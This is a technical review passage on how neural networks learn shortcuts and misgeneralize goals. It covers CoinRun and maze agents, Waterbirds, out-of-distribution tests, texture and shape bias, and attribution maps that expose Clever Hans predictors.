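An agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it, so the success rate alone can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. The difference could come entirely from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

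Langosco and colleagues also checked whether their agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. They made the wall passable, and the agent kept running right in all 114 episodes when it reached the wall. "Go right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

An agent can learn to seek the coin without seeing it everywhere during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent needed more variety. It had to find a piece of cheese, which they placed at random within a region in the top right corner during training. The agent got better at finding cheese elsewhere as the region grew, but it still relied on location until the region was quite large.

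Engineers can also make better use of rare informative levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested training methods that favour levels with high regret, where the agent's reward falls far short of the best possible. An agent that always runs to the same corner has high regret when the cheese is somewhere else, so these methods select such levels more often. In a maze game where 1% of the available levels had the cheese away from the corner, all of these methods produced agents that went to the cheese, whereas random sampling did not. The methods still need some levels that distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the corner.

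### Diverse levels and features people can recognise

Diversity may also affect how easily people can understand a trained network. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) searched a CoinRun agent for features, which are patterns in the input that parts of the network respond to. They recognised many, including coins, buzzsaws and the edges of platforms, but mainly in one middle layer and only when the agent had trained on many levels.

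The diversity hypothesis holds that a network will usually develop features people can understand at a given level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, if its training data vary enough at that level, but not otherwise. The hypothesis came from studying a network trained on the game CoinRun, which varies the arrangement of objects from level to level but not their appearance or the basic rules. The network's interpretable features were likewise about objects. Its earlier layers seemed mostly to have memorised colour patterns, and its later layers responded to mixtures that were hard to interpret.

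To test the hypothesis, Hilton and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then rated eight features of each agent. The table averages the results over agents and raters.

| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% |
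| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% |

Agents had almost perfect success on their training levels, however many they trained on, so only testing on new levels showed that agents with few training levels had memorised them. The share of interpretable features rose over roughly the same range as success on new levels, as the hypothesis predicts. But the ratings were subjective, the raters could partly guess how many levels an agent had seen, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

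An interpretable feature does not show what goal an agent has learned. An agent may have a feature that detects coins because a coin marks the end of each training level. Langosco and colleagues' agent trained on 100,000 levels and still ran past the coin.

### When a model stops recalling its training tasks

The robot and game experiments mostly changed the amount and variety of data together or kept the amount fixed. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied them separately. They studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Each task had a hidden list of eight numbers, w, and each example paired an input x with

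y = w · x + noise

The model saw up to 16 such examples and had to predict y for each new x.

Raventós and colleagues trained small Transformers on a fixed number of tasks and compared their predictions with two ideal strategies. The first is to recall the training tasks. It checks how well each stored w fits the examples in the prompt and averages them, with a weight for each proportional to

e^(−E / 2σ²)

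where E is the sum of that task's squared errors so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. No other strategy predicts better on the training tasks, but recall does badly on a new task unless its w is close to a stored one. The second strategy, ridge regression, calculates w directly from the examples and is the best strategy when w could be anything.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the Transformers behaved like recall and did poorly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, their behaviour moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more examples of the same tasks moved the model towards recall, but above the threshold it moved the model towards ridge regression and improved its predictions on new tasks.

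These results also complicate the idea that diversity works by making rival rules give different predictions. The two strategies gave different predictions throughout training, and recall always had the lower training loss. The Transformers that learned the general method therefore did slightly worse on their training tasks than perfect recall would have done. Recall would also have scored higher in a test on fresh examples of those tasks, even though the general method is better for learning new tasks.

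A likely explanation is that recall becomes harder as the number of tasks grows, because the network has to store a separate w for each. This fits the finding that the threshold was higher for networks with more layers or wider internal representations. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold. The threshold also rose with the number of values in w, so these figures are a poor guide to how many tasks a large language model would need.

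### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

The best-known case for images is CLIP, a model that learns to match photographs with captions from the web. When researchers tested it on unfamiliar kinds of photograph, it lost much less accuracy than earlier models. The improvement could have come from the size of its training set, learning with captions instead of fixed labels, its loss function or the photographs themselves.

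Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, ruled out the first three explanations for the large gain. Robustness changed substantially, however, when they switched the training data from ImageNet photographs with captions to YFCC, a collection of photographs from Flickr. They conclude that the training distribution mattered most and that other factors had little or no effect. In their view, captions help mainly by making it easier to assemble a varied training set. The result is strong evidence that the amount of data does not explain the gain, but it does not show which property of the web photographs was responsible. They may contain more kinds of object and setting, more unusual combinations of the two, or both.

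### Choosing tasks that reward the right method

Adding another kind of training example does not always help. For instance, BERT trained on a mixture of two kinds of logic problem still failed on a third. Pang and Wang (2026) compared different additions to a language model's training in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*.

Pang and Wang gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another. The model was rewarded for finding inputs that produce a given output. In the original training tasks, several inputs could produce the same output, and the model had to find two of them. For example, one function replaces each digit with the rounded-down average of that digit and the next. The model could work backwards from the output, which Pang and Wang call derivation, or guess whole strings and check them, which they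 call enumeration.

One version of the model trained only on these tasks. For the other, half the training tasks used functions with exactly one right input for each output, such as reversing the string and adding 1 to every digit. Both versions scored about 91% to 92% on new functions of the original kind. Pang and Wang then tested them on functions whose output is longer or shorter than the input. The version with mixed training scored 25.2%, and the other scored 6.0%. Over three training runs, the scores averaged 21.7% and 5.3%.

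The versions also used different methods. On familiar kinds of problem, the version trained only on the original tasks used derivation 85% of the time, so it had mostly learned the intended method. On the functions that change the length, it used derivation 48% of the time, compared with 92% for the version with mixed training. Some of the bracket networks had similarly switched rules on unfamiliar strings. Another language model classified the methods, and its labels matched human labels on 96 of 100 sampled answers.

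Variety alone did not explain the improvement. When Pang and Wang added more functions of the original kind to the first version's training, so that both versions had the same number of functions, accuracy on the harder tests did not improve. The single-answer functions probably helped because they made guessing much less rewarding. Only one of the 100,000 possible five-digit inputs is right, so trying inputs one by one rarely succeeds within the length limit, while deriving the answer is straightforward. Guessing has a better chance on the original tasks, where several inputs can be right. The useful addition was therefore a kind of task on which the two methods earned different rewards, much like the levels with a moved coin.

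When three quarters of the tasks had a single answer, the model used derivation, the right method, even more often than with an equal mixture, but it solved fewer problems. It made arithmetic mistakes and had less practice at finding several answers to the same problem. Pang and Wang also chose a model for which the original tasks were neither too hard nor too easy. The newer Qwen3-4B reached 97.8% on them after only 20 training steps, so a similar study of a stronger model would need harder tasks.

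## Tests on different data and what they can settle

Pang and Wang could see the benefit of their added tasks only because they also tested the model on functions unlike those in its training. An out-of-distribution test like this can show that a network relies on a shortcut. But the result depends on which inputs the test's designers chose, and a network can fail for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

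### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues describe a stress test as a check on a contract. A contract is an explicit, falsifiable statement of how a network should behave, such as "this network recognises birds equally well on land and on water". They distinguish three ways to check a contract.

A stratified evaluation splits an ordinary test set by some attribute, such as the background of a photograph, and compares accuracy between the groups. It needs no new examples, but someone must have recorded the attribute. An example would be scoring the grass rule separately on the 200 mismatched cow photographs.

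A shifted evaluation measures average accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a specific way. Researchers can apply the same transformation to every test image, as they did to make the pixelated ImageNet photographs, or collect new images under different conditions, as they did for ObjectNet.

A contrastive evaluation uses matched pairs, such as the same bird against two backgrounds, and checks whether the change alters the network's answer. This can reveal behaviour that doesn't show up in average accuracy. For example, a network deciding between two kinds of bird might get 90% right both on the original photographs and after a change of background. If it got the same birds wrong both times, the change had no effect on its answers. If it got a different 10% wrong each time, the change altered its answer for 20% of the birds.

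The tester needs both pairs that should get the same answer and pairs that should get different answers. A network that always answers "landbird" will pass any test that changes only the background, so some pairs must change the bird and keep the background the same.

### Waterbirds, group by group

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water. About 95% of the training images show a bird against its usual background.

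| Group | Training images | Share of training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

The test set contains far more of the unusual combinations than a random split would. A random test set of the same size would have about 68 waterbirds on land, and an accuracy of 60% on them would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The actual test set has 642 such images, which reduces the margin to about 4 points.

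To estimate in-distribution accuracy from this test set, the researchers weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training images. A rule that uses only the background would score 95.0% on this average and 0% on both unusual groups. The table shows results for three ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. Group DRO is a training method that focuses on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

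| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Standard, with a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, with the same strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |

An engineer who compared only the averages would choose the first network, although the third is much better on the worst group. Classifying every waterbird on land correctly would have raised the first network's average by only about half a point.

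The first network also classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It had probably memorised some of these exceptions, much as the linear model in Puli and colleagues' study used noise to fit its exceptions. But the network did not rely on the background alone, or it would have scored 0% on the worst group.

A low score for waterbirds on land could be partly due to the rarity of waterbirds, since the training set has more than three landbirds for every waterbird. Comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water isolates the effect of the background.

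Accuracy does not always differ much between groups. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained standard networks on several medical datasets. On GRACE, an international registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome, average accuracy was 95.1% and accuracy on the worst group was 93.3%. On MIMIC-IV, a collection of intensive care records, the figures were 80.0% and 72.1%. The average was therefore a good guide to accuracy on every recorded group in GRACE, but less so in MIMIC-IV.

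These figures cover only the groups that someone thought to define. Gourabathina and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where the clinically important groups changed as new variants and vaccines appeared. They also proved that incomplete knowledge of the groups limits Group DRO. Any division of the population contains at least one group whose omission has one of two results. Either standard training already does as well as possible on the worst of the remaining groups, or Group DRO can return a network that does worse than standard training on the omitted group. The theorem does not imply that every omission does harm.

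### What makes a shifted test informative

Geirhos and colleagues propose three conditions for a good out-of-distribution test. The new data must clearly differ from the training data, the test must have a well-defined intended solution, and most current models must perform poorly on the test.

The difference between the two datasets need not be visible to people. Researchers can detect it by training a classifier to tell the datasets apart. The test must also have an intended solution, which rules out tasks such as asking a network trained on photographs to classify white noise, because white noise has no right answer.

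The requirement that models struggle is harder to defend as a standard of evidence. Geirhos and colleagues include it for a practical reason, since researchers have limited time and most conceivable tests are uninteresting. This is sensible advice about where to look for problems, but keeping only the tests that models fail will make networks look worse than they are. For example, ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that several leading models consistently got wrong. A low score on it shows that such photographs exist, but not how often a network will be given them.

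The requirement also makes a test's quality depend on how other networks perform. Suppose one network passes a test for reliance on grass while most others fail. If the others later improve, the test no longer meets the requirement, yet the first network's result is just as informative as before. A test is informative if the rival rules produce different answers on it, and this can be true even if every current model passes.

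### Accuracy on the line

The best argument for trusting in-distribution accuracy comes from comparing many networks on the same shifted test. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But the networks ranked in nearly the same order by accuracy, and a gain on the old test usually came with a larger gain on the new one. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to years of tuning networks on the old test sets.

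Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison in *Accuracy on the Line*. They plotted each network's accuracy on shifted data against its in-distribution accuracy. The points fell close to a straight line for new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images from later years, and photographs of wild animals from cameras in new places. Networks with different architectures, amounts of training data and lengths of training mostly lay on the same line.

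The axes use a probit scale, which stretches the differences near 0% and 100%. A simplified version of the researchers' theory explains why this scale produces a line. Suppose that a classifier's output has a bell-shaped distribution within each class. Its accuracy is then Φ(m), where m is the distance from the average output to the decision boundary, in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the shift multiplies every classifier's m by the same factor k, then

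Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = k × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy)

which is a straight line with slope k. With k = 0.7, classifiers that score 90%, 95% and 99% in distribution score about 81.5%, 87.5% and 94.8% on the shifted data.

Where such a line holds, an engineer can choose the network with the best in-distribution score and expect it to be among the best on the shifted data too. The engineer can also use the line to predict roughly how much accuracy the network will lose. Researchers measure how much a robustness method helps by how far it raises a network above the line, which is how they could tell that CLIP was unusually robust for its ImageNet accuracy.

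But predicting a rank order does not show which rule the networks learned. Suppose every network in a comparison relies partly on grass to recognize cows, and the more accurate ones detect both cows and grass better. The networks could keep the same order on photographs with less grass even though none had learned the intended solution. The correlation would show that they have similar strengths and weaknesses.

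The line is also most useful for comparing networks whose accuracies are far apart. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50 had nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet, and the small differences between them did not predict their accuracy on pixelated photographs.

### When the line breaks or reverses

Miller and colleagues also reported that the correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images and for tissue slides from a new hospital in the Camelyon17 dataset.

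A small calculation shows how a shortcut can reverse the relationship. Give a linear classifier an intended feature with an average value of 1.5 in the direction of the correct class, and a shortcut feature with an average of 1. Both vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier also receives an input of pure noise with the same spread. If its weights are w₁, w₂ and w₃, with squares that sum to 1, its in-distribution accuracy is

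Φ(1.5w₁ + w₂)

The noise input adds nothing to the sum, so any weight on it leaves less for the useful features. If the shortcut now points to the wrong class as strongly as it used to point to the right one, accuracy becomes

Φ(1.5w₁ − w₂)

The table compares five classifiers. The first three use the two features in the ratio that is best in distribution, but with different amounts of noise.

| Classifier | In distribution | Shortcut reversed |
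|---|---|---|
| Best ratio, much weight on noise | 86.0% | 66.1% |
| Best ratio, some weight on noise | 92.5% | 71.0% |
| Best ratio, no noise | 96.4% | 75.6% |
| Less weight on the shortcut, no noise | 96.0% | 85.7% |
| Intended feature only, no noise | 93.3% | 93.3% |

A researcher who tested only the first three classifiers would find that accuracy on the shifted data rises with in-distribution accuracy, with the points exactly on a line on the probit scale. Testing only the last three would give the opposite result. The data and the shift are the same in both cases, so the apparent relationship depends on which classifiers the researcher includes.

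Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier comparisons may have missed a trade-off between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on shifted data, because ordinary training tends to produce networks that rely on similar features. They therefore trained networks with a method that pushes them towards different features. On Camelyon17 and several other real datasets, they found cases where higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower accuracy on shifted data. In such cases, an engineer who selects networks by in-distribution accuracy would miss the best ones for the new setting.

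In a similar case, the more robust version of Tanaka and colleagues' algorithm-selection network scored lower on the original test. Such examples show that in-distribution accuracy can be misleading, but not how often it is.

Researchers have designed many methods to stop networks from using unstable correlations, yet standard training often does best on the popular benchmarks for these methods. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many of these benchmarks do not change the correlations enough to penalise a network for using them. They derived conditions under which a distribution shift can reliably measure reliance on a shortcut, and showed that accuracy in and out of distribution should not have a strong positive correlation under those conditions. Most of the benchmarks they examined have a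 strong positive correlation between the two accuracies.

Suppose the new data weaken the shortcut's average from 1 to 0.8 without reversing it. Of the five classifiers, the third, which relies heavily on the shortcut, then scores 95.5%, while the one that uses only the intended feature still scores 93.3%. The third classifier stays ahead until the shortcut has lost more than half its strength, so a milder shift would make the intended solution look worse.

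This is a good reason not to treat success on such a benchmark as evidence that a network avoids shortcuts. But a line alone does not prove that a benchmark is unsuitable. The first three classifiers lie on a line even when the shortcut reverses, because they all use it in the same proportion. To judge the benchmark, a researcher has to include networks that differ in how much they use the shortcut.

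The argument also matters less to someone who only needs right answers in a particular setting. If satellite images over the next few years resemble those in the shifted test, the line is useful evidence that the most accurate current network will remain a good choice. In terms of the stars and moons example, the line supports the claim about behaviour more than the claim about features.

### Texture, shape and the design of a test

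Researchers have devised many different tests of whether networks recognise objects by shape. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) describes an early one. The researchers filled 40 object silhouettes with the surface texture of a different object and showed them to VGG-19, a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. The network's top-ranked label matched the shape for only 5 of the 40. But shape seemed to count for more than texture when the objects were artefacts, and for less when they were animals.

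Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made the dispute well known with *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used an image-editing method called style transfer to produce cue-conflict images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They then counted how often people and networks chose the category of the shape, S, or that of the texture, T, and defined

shape bias = S / (S + T)

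People had a shape bias of about 96%, compared with about 22% for ResNet-50. The same architecture reached about 81% when trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture a poor guide to the label. The original network's low shape bias therefore came at least partly from its training data.

An image with two cues has no obvious right answer, so it meets Geirhos and colleagues' requirement for a well-defined intended solution only if people's preference for shape sets the standard. The formula also omits every answer that matches neither cue. A network that chooses the shape for 20 of 100 images and the texture for 5 has a shape bias of 80%. A network that chooses the shape for 60 and the texture for 40 has a shape bias of 60%, although it recognises three times as many shapes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing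 Across Vision Models* (2025) points out that the score can rise because a network has become better at shape or worse at texture.

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) compared people with five leading networks on images that combined one object's outline with another's texture. The networks identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, so by the cue-conflict formula they had a slight preference for shape. People identified the shape in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%. The researchers told people which cue to use, but read both answers from the networks' probabilities. They concluded that this difference in tasks could not explain people's advantage, because the networks' shape and texture answers together came to only about 61% of trials, compared with people's 87% for shape alone.

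A network that resists changes of texture does not necessarily use overall shape. Wen, Li and Lee (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Shape Bias?*, found that networks trained on restyled images learned to ignore style, but mainly by using local detail. Such a network might recognise a cat from the outline of an ear without using the arrangement of the ears, body and tail. Wen, Li and Lee therefore distorted the overall shape of objects while keeping their texture. Networks with a high shape bias on the older test did not do well on this one.

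In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original conclusion. They avoided the forced choice by removing one kind of information at a time and measuring how much accuracy fell. For example, shuffling the tiles of an image breaks up its overall shape, and smoothing its surfaces removes texture. On this measure, convolutional networks relied mostly on local shape. Newer architectures and training methods reduced this reliance considerably. Shape mattered most for everyday photographs, colour for medical images and texture for satellite images.

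The two results conflict less than their titles suggest, because style transfer changes fine edges as well as surface patterns. A network that depends on local edges may therefore lose the evidence it needs to identify the original object and choose the category of the new texture. That answer would count as a preference for texture in the cue-conflict test, but the same network would count as relying on local shape in Burgert and colleagues' test, which removes texture and local shape separately. Neither result implies that the network uses overall shape as people do.

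A study in the journal *iScience* tested recognition by overall shape more directly in September 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs, using 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some versions showed only a black silhouette, and others only a patch of texture, such as fur. In others, many small copies of an object filled the picture, which preserved the object's details but removed its single large outline. No network matched the human pattern in every condition. When only the overall silhouette could identify the object, the networks consistently did worse than people.

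Breaking up the outline gives a similar result. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with 1,038 networks on fragmented pictures of objects from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels. The team's earlier paper, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), reports that most networks did barely better than chance, and only those trained on billions of images began to approach human performance.

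However, networks can use overall shape in some conditions. Visual anagrams are pairs of pictures made from the same small patches in different arrangements, so one might show a wolf and the other an elephant. A network gets credit only if it recognises both, which it cannot do from an unordered collection of patches. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* tested 86 networks and found that scores varied widely. Large Transformers trained without labels or with captions scored highest. These networks may still have trouble with silhouettes, which lack the textures that the anagrams keep.

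Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that a very large Transformer had a shape bias of 87% on the cue-conflict test, much closer to people's 96% than to ResNet-50's 22%.

Researchers still disagree about the cause of texture bias. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that it comes from the architecture of purely feed-forward convolutional networks, which pass information in one direction only, and that more data will not remove it. The rise in ResNet-50's shape bias after training on restyled images is evidence against this if shape bias measures how much a network relies on shape. Wen and colleagues' finding about local detail weakens that evidence, so the disagreement about the cause depends partly on what the test measures.

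### What a failure shows

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from the study of language and child development. Competence is what a system knows or can compute, and performance is what it does in a particular situation. A person who knows the rules of grammar may still lose track of a long sentence because their memory is limited. Likewise, a network can have an ability that test conditions prevent it from using.

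Limits on either people or machines can distort comparisons between them. Some tiny changes to an image make a network misclassify it but go unnoticed by people, perhaps because the human eye cannot register them. People usually answer in their own words, while an image network must choose from a fixed list of labels. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone gave people a choice of labels for images that had fooled networks, and people could often guess which label the network had chosen. Firestone therefore recommends giving people and machines similar constraints, or adapting the task to each so that both have a fair chance to show the ability.

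A network that misclassifies a black silhouette may be unable to use overall shape. Or it may be able to use shape in photographs but respond badly to large areas of solid black, which were rare in its training images, whereas people have seen many shadows, signs and drawings. To separate these explanations, researchers could train the network briefly on silhouettes of some objects and test it on silhouettes of others. Success would suggest that the unfamiliarity of silhouettes caused much of the original failure, although the extra training might also have taught the network something new.

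The pattern of errors sometimes reveals a hidden ability, as it did in ALBERT-xxlarge's answers to the WinoGrande pairs. Testers can also look for a condition that is just as unfamiliar to the network but does not affect the suspected shortcut. If accuracy falls equally in both conditions, unfamiliarity is the more likely cause.

Failing a test is weaker evidence that a network learned a shortcut if a network with the intended solution would often fail too. Suppose a network using a shortcut fails a test 95% of the time, and a network with the intended solution fails it 40% of the time because the images look strange. A failure then favours the shortcut by a factor of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. A pass favours the intended solution by a factor of 0.60/0.05, or 12, so it is much stronger evidence than a failure. Cleaner images might reduce the intended solution's failure rate to 5%, and a failure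 would then favour the shortcut by a factor of 19.

These sums do not show whether the missing performance matters. A network that can recognise cows only in full-colour photographs does not meet the needs of users who will give it silhouettes, whether or not a different test would reveal some competence.

### What a pass rules out

When a network passes a test on different data, the result is evidence against the unintended solutions that would have failed it. In the stars and moons task, Geirhos and colleagues note that varying the objects' size would immediately expose a network that counted white pixels. But if the stars and moons stayed in their usual places, a network that used location would still pass. Moving the objects without changing their size would expose the network that used location but not the one that counted pixels. A test that varied size and location independently could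 rule out both solutions, but a network might still pass by detecting only the sharp points of a star.

In the bracket task that Li, Kaufmann and colleagues studied, a test can easily miss a rule that nobody expected. A researcher who wanted to distinguish counting from nesting might choose strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network that only counts would accept them, so rejecting them rules out counting. But a network that checks whether the first bracket is an opening one would also reject them. Of the three rules, only nesting rejects "())(", so this string distinguishes nesting from the other two.

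## What inspection of the network can show

A test on new data can distinguish only between the rules its designer thought to compare. Researchers can also study how the network reaches its answers. They can map the input regions that influenced an answer, which gives the weakest evidence, or measure what information a layer contains. The strongest evidence comes from changing something inside the network and observing the effect on the output, because this shows what the answer depends on.

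### Maps of the decisive region

An attribution map scores each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to an answer. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the network's output score and passes it backwards through the layers. In the simplest version, each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit holds a share of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. Nothing is lost on the way, so the pixel scores Rₚ add up to the output:

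Σ Rₚ = f(x)

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied this method to a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small patches of an image statistically. The two models performed almost equally well on horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs, with 81.6 and 80.5 out of 100 on a standard ranking score. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a photographer's copyright tag.

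The researchers confirmed this by editing the photographs, in which the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. When they cut out the tag, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the neural network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older classifier changed its classification from car to horse.

The neural network had its own shortcut, which the researchers missed when they inspected its maps by eye but found with a program that groups similar maps. One group of aeroplane maps highlighted the edges of the images, where software had padded the photographs into squares by repeating the border pixels. Around aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

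Maps can also be evidence that a network learned the intended solution. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained a network to play Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. During training, the highlighted regions shifted from the ball to the paddle and then to the sides of the wall, where the network had learned to dig a tunnel and send the ball behind the bricks, as good human players do.

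*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to models that learn without task labels. Developers often build many classifiers on one such model, so a flaw in it can spread to all of them. The researchers built a classifier on PubMedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images, to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 88.6%, with both classes weighted equally. The X-rays came from two collections, one of which contained no COVID-19 cases. The classifier got every X-ray in that collection right, but in the other it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the X-rays without the disease.

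Kauffmann and colleagues then mapped which parts of two X-rays made PubMedCLIP treat them as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 cases, the maps highlighted text printed on both images. Unlike comparing accuracy between the collections, this analysis did not require knowing which collection an image came from.

A map can highlight a region without showing how much accuracy depends on it. CLIP's maps for two garbage trucks highlighted a logo in the corner. When the researchers added the logo to every test image, CLIP's accuracy at classifying eight kinds of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. The drop shows that the logo affected CLIP's predictions, but CLIP must also have used much else in the images.

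Some shortcuts are not confined to one part of an image. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple defect detector that compares photographs of products with photographs of flawless ones. Maps of the pixels that influenced the detector mostly highlighted the real defects, with some unexplained activity in the background. Maps that also separated coarse from fine detail showed that this activity came from very fine detail. When the researchers switched to a better method of resizing images, which smooths such detail away, the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%.

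Averaging maps over a whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) describes an audit method that avoids this by working image by image. It compares the audited network with two others, one trained for the same task on roughly balanced data and one trained to predict the suspected shortcut attribute. It divides each image into a grid and ranks the squares by importance to each network. It then measures how far the audited network agrees with the attribute network beyond what the balanced network explains, and groups images with similar patterns.

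The groups had different error rates on five datasets, so an auditor could start with the images most likely to be misclassified. Achara and colleagues also found that suppressing the network's shortcut regions while amplifying its task regions generally reduced performance gaps between subgroups. The auditor still has to name the suspected attribute and have labels for it.

Engineers can also use maps during training. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) masked the regions that most affected each answer and trained the network to give the right answer without them. A network that recognises a swan by its head then has to learn to use the neck and wings too. For a version of CLIP, this raised accuracy by 5.7% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and by 18% on ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The gain in distribution suggests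 that the network had not been using some useful evidence.

### Shortcuts nobody suspected

The horse tag was easy to recognise once a map had highlighted it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether maps would help someone who did not know what to look for. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images. They counted a network as relying on the added signal if putting it in other images switched the network's prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

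When an image contained the tag, the maps of these networks highlighted it. But maps of images without the tag did not reliably show that the network had learned to use it, and none of the mapping methods worked well for the blur. The maps also often highlighted the tag in networks that ignored it. Whether a network uses a highlighted region therefore needs to be tested, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did by removing and inserting the tag.

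Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to say, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. For classifiers that relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 4 without any explanation. People who saw an explanation but had not been warned about planted signals gave a median of 3, so they did not clearly reject the classifiers. Among people who had been warned, only one explanation method lowered the median to 2. That method measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user names, so it also requires the user to suspect a particular signal beforehand.

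Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanation maps contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 networks that relied on a planted signal and 100 that did not, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart from a single map. On maps from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the signal, compared with 50% for guessing. For images from the affected class, it did well even when the image did not contain the signal.

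These images were simple drawn shapes, so the results may not hold for medical scans. The classifier also needed examples of networks with a known shortcut, and an engineer worried about an unknown shortcut does not have such examples.

### Holding a feature and using it

A network may carry information that has little effect on its answers. Researchers look for information in a layer with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from that layer's activity. If a probe can identify the bird in a photo from a late layer of an image network, that layer holds information about the bird, even if the network's answers depend mainly on the background.

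Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks often learn the intended features even when their predictions depend on spurious ones. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. On ordinary test images, its accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it rose to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on birds against grey. The first network had learned to recognise the birds, but the backgrounds often caused it to misclassify them.

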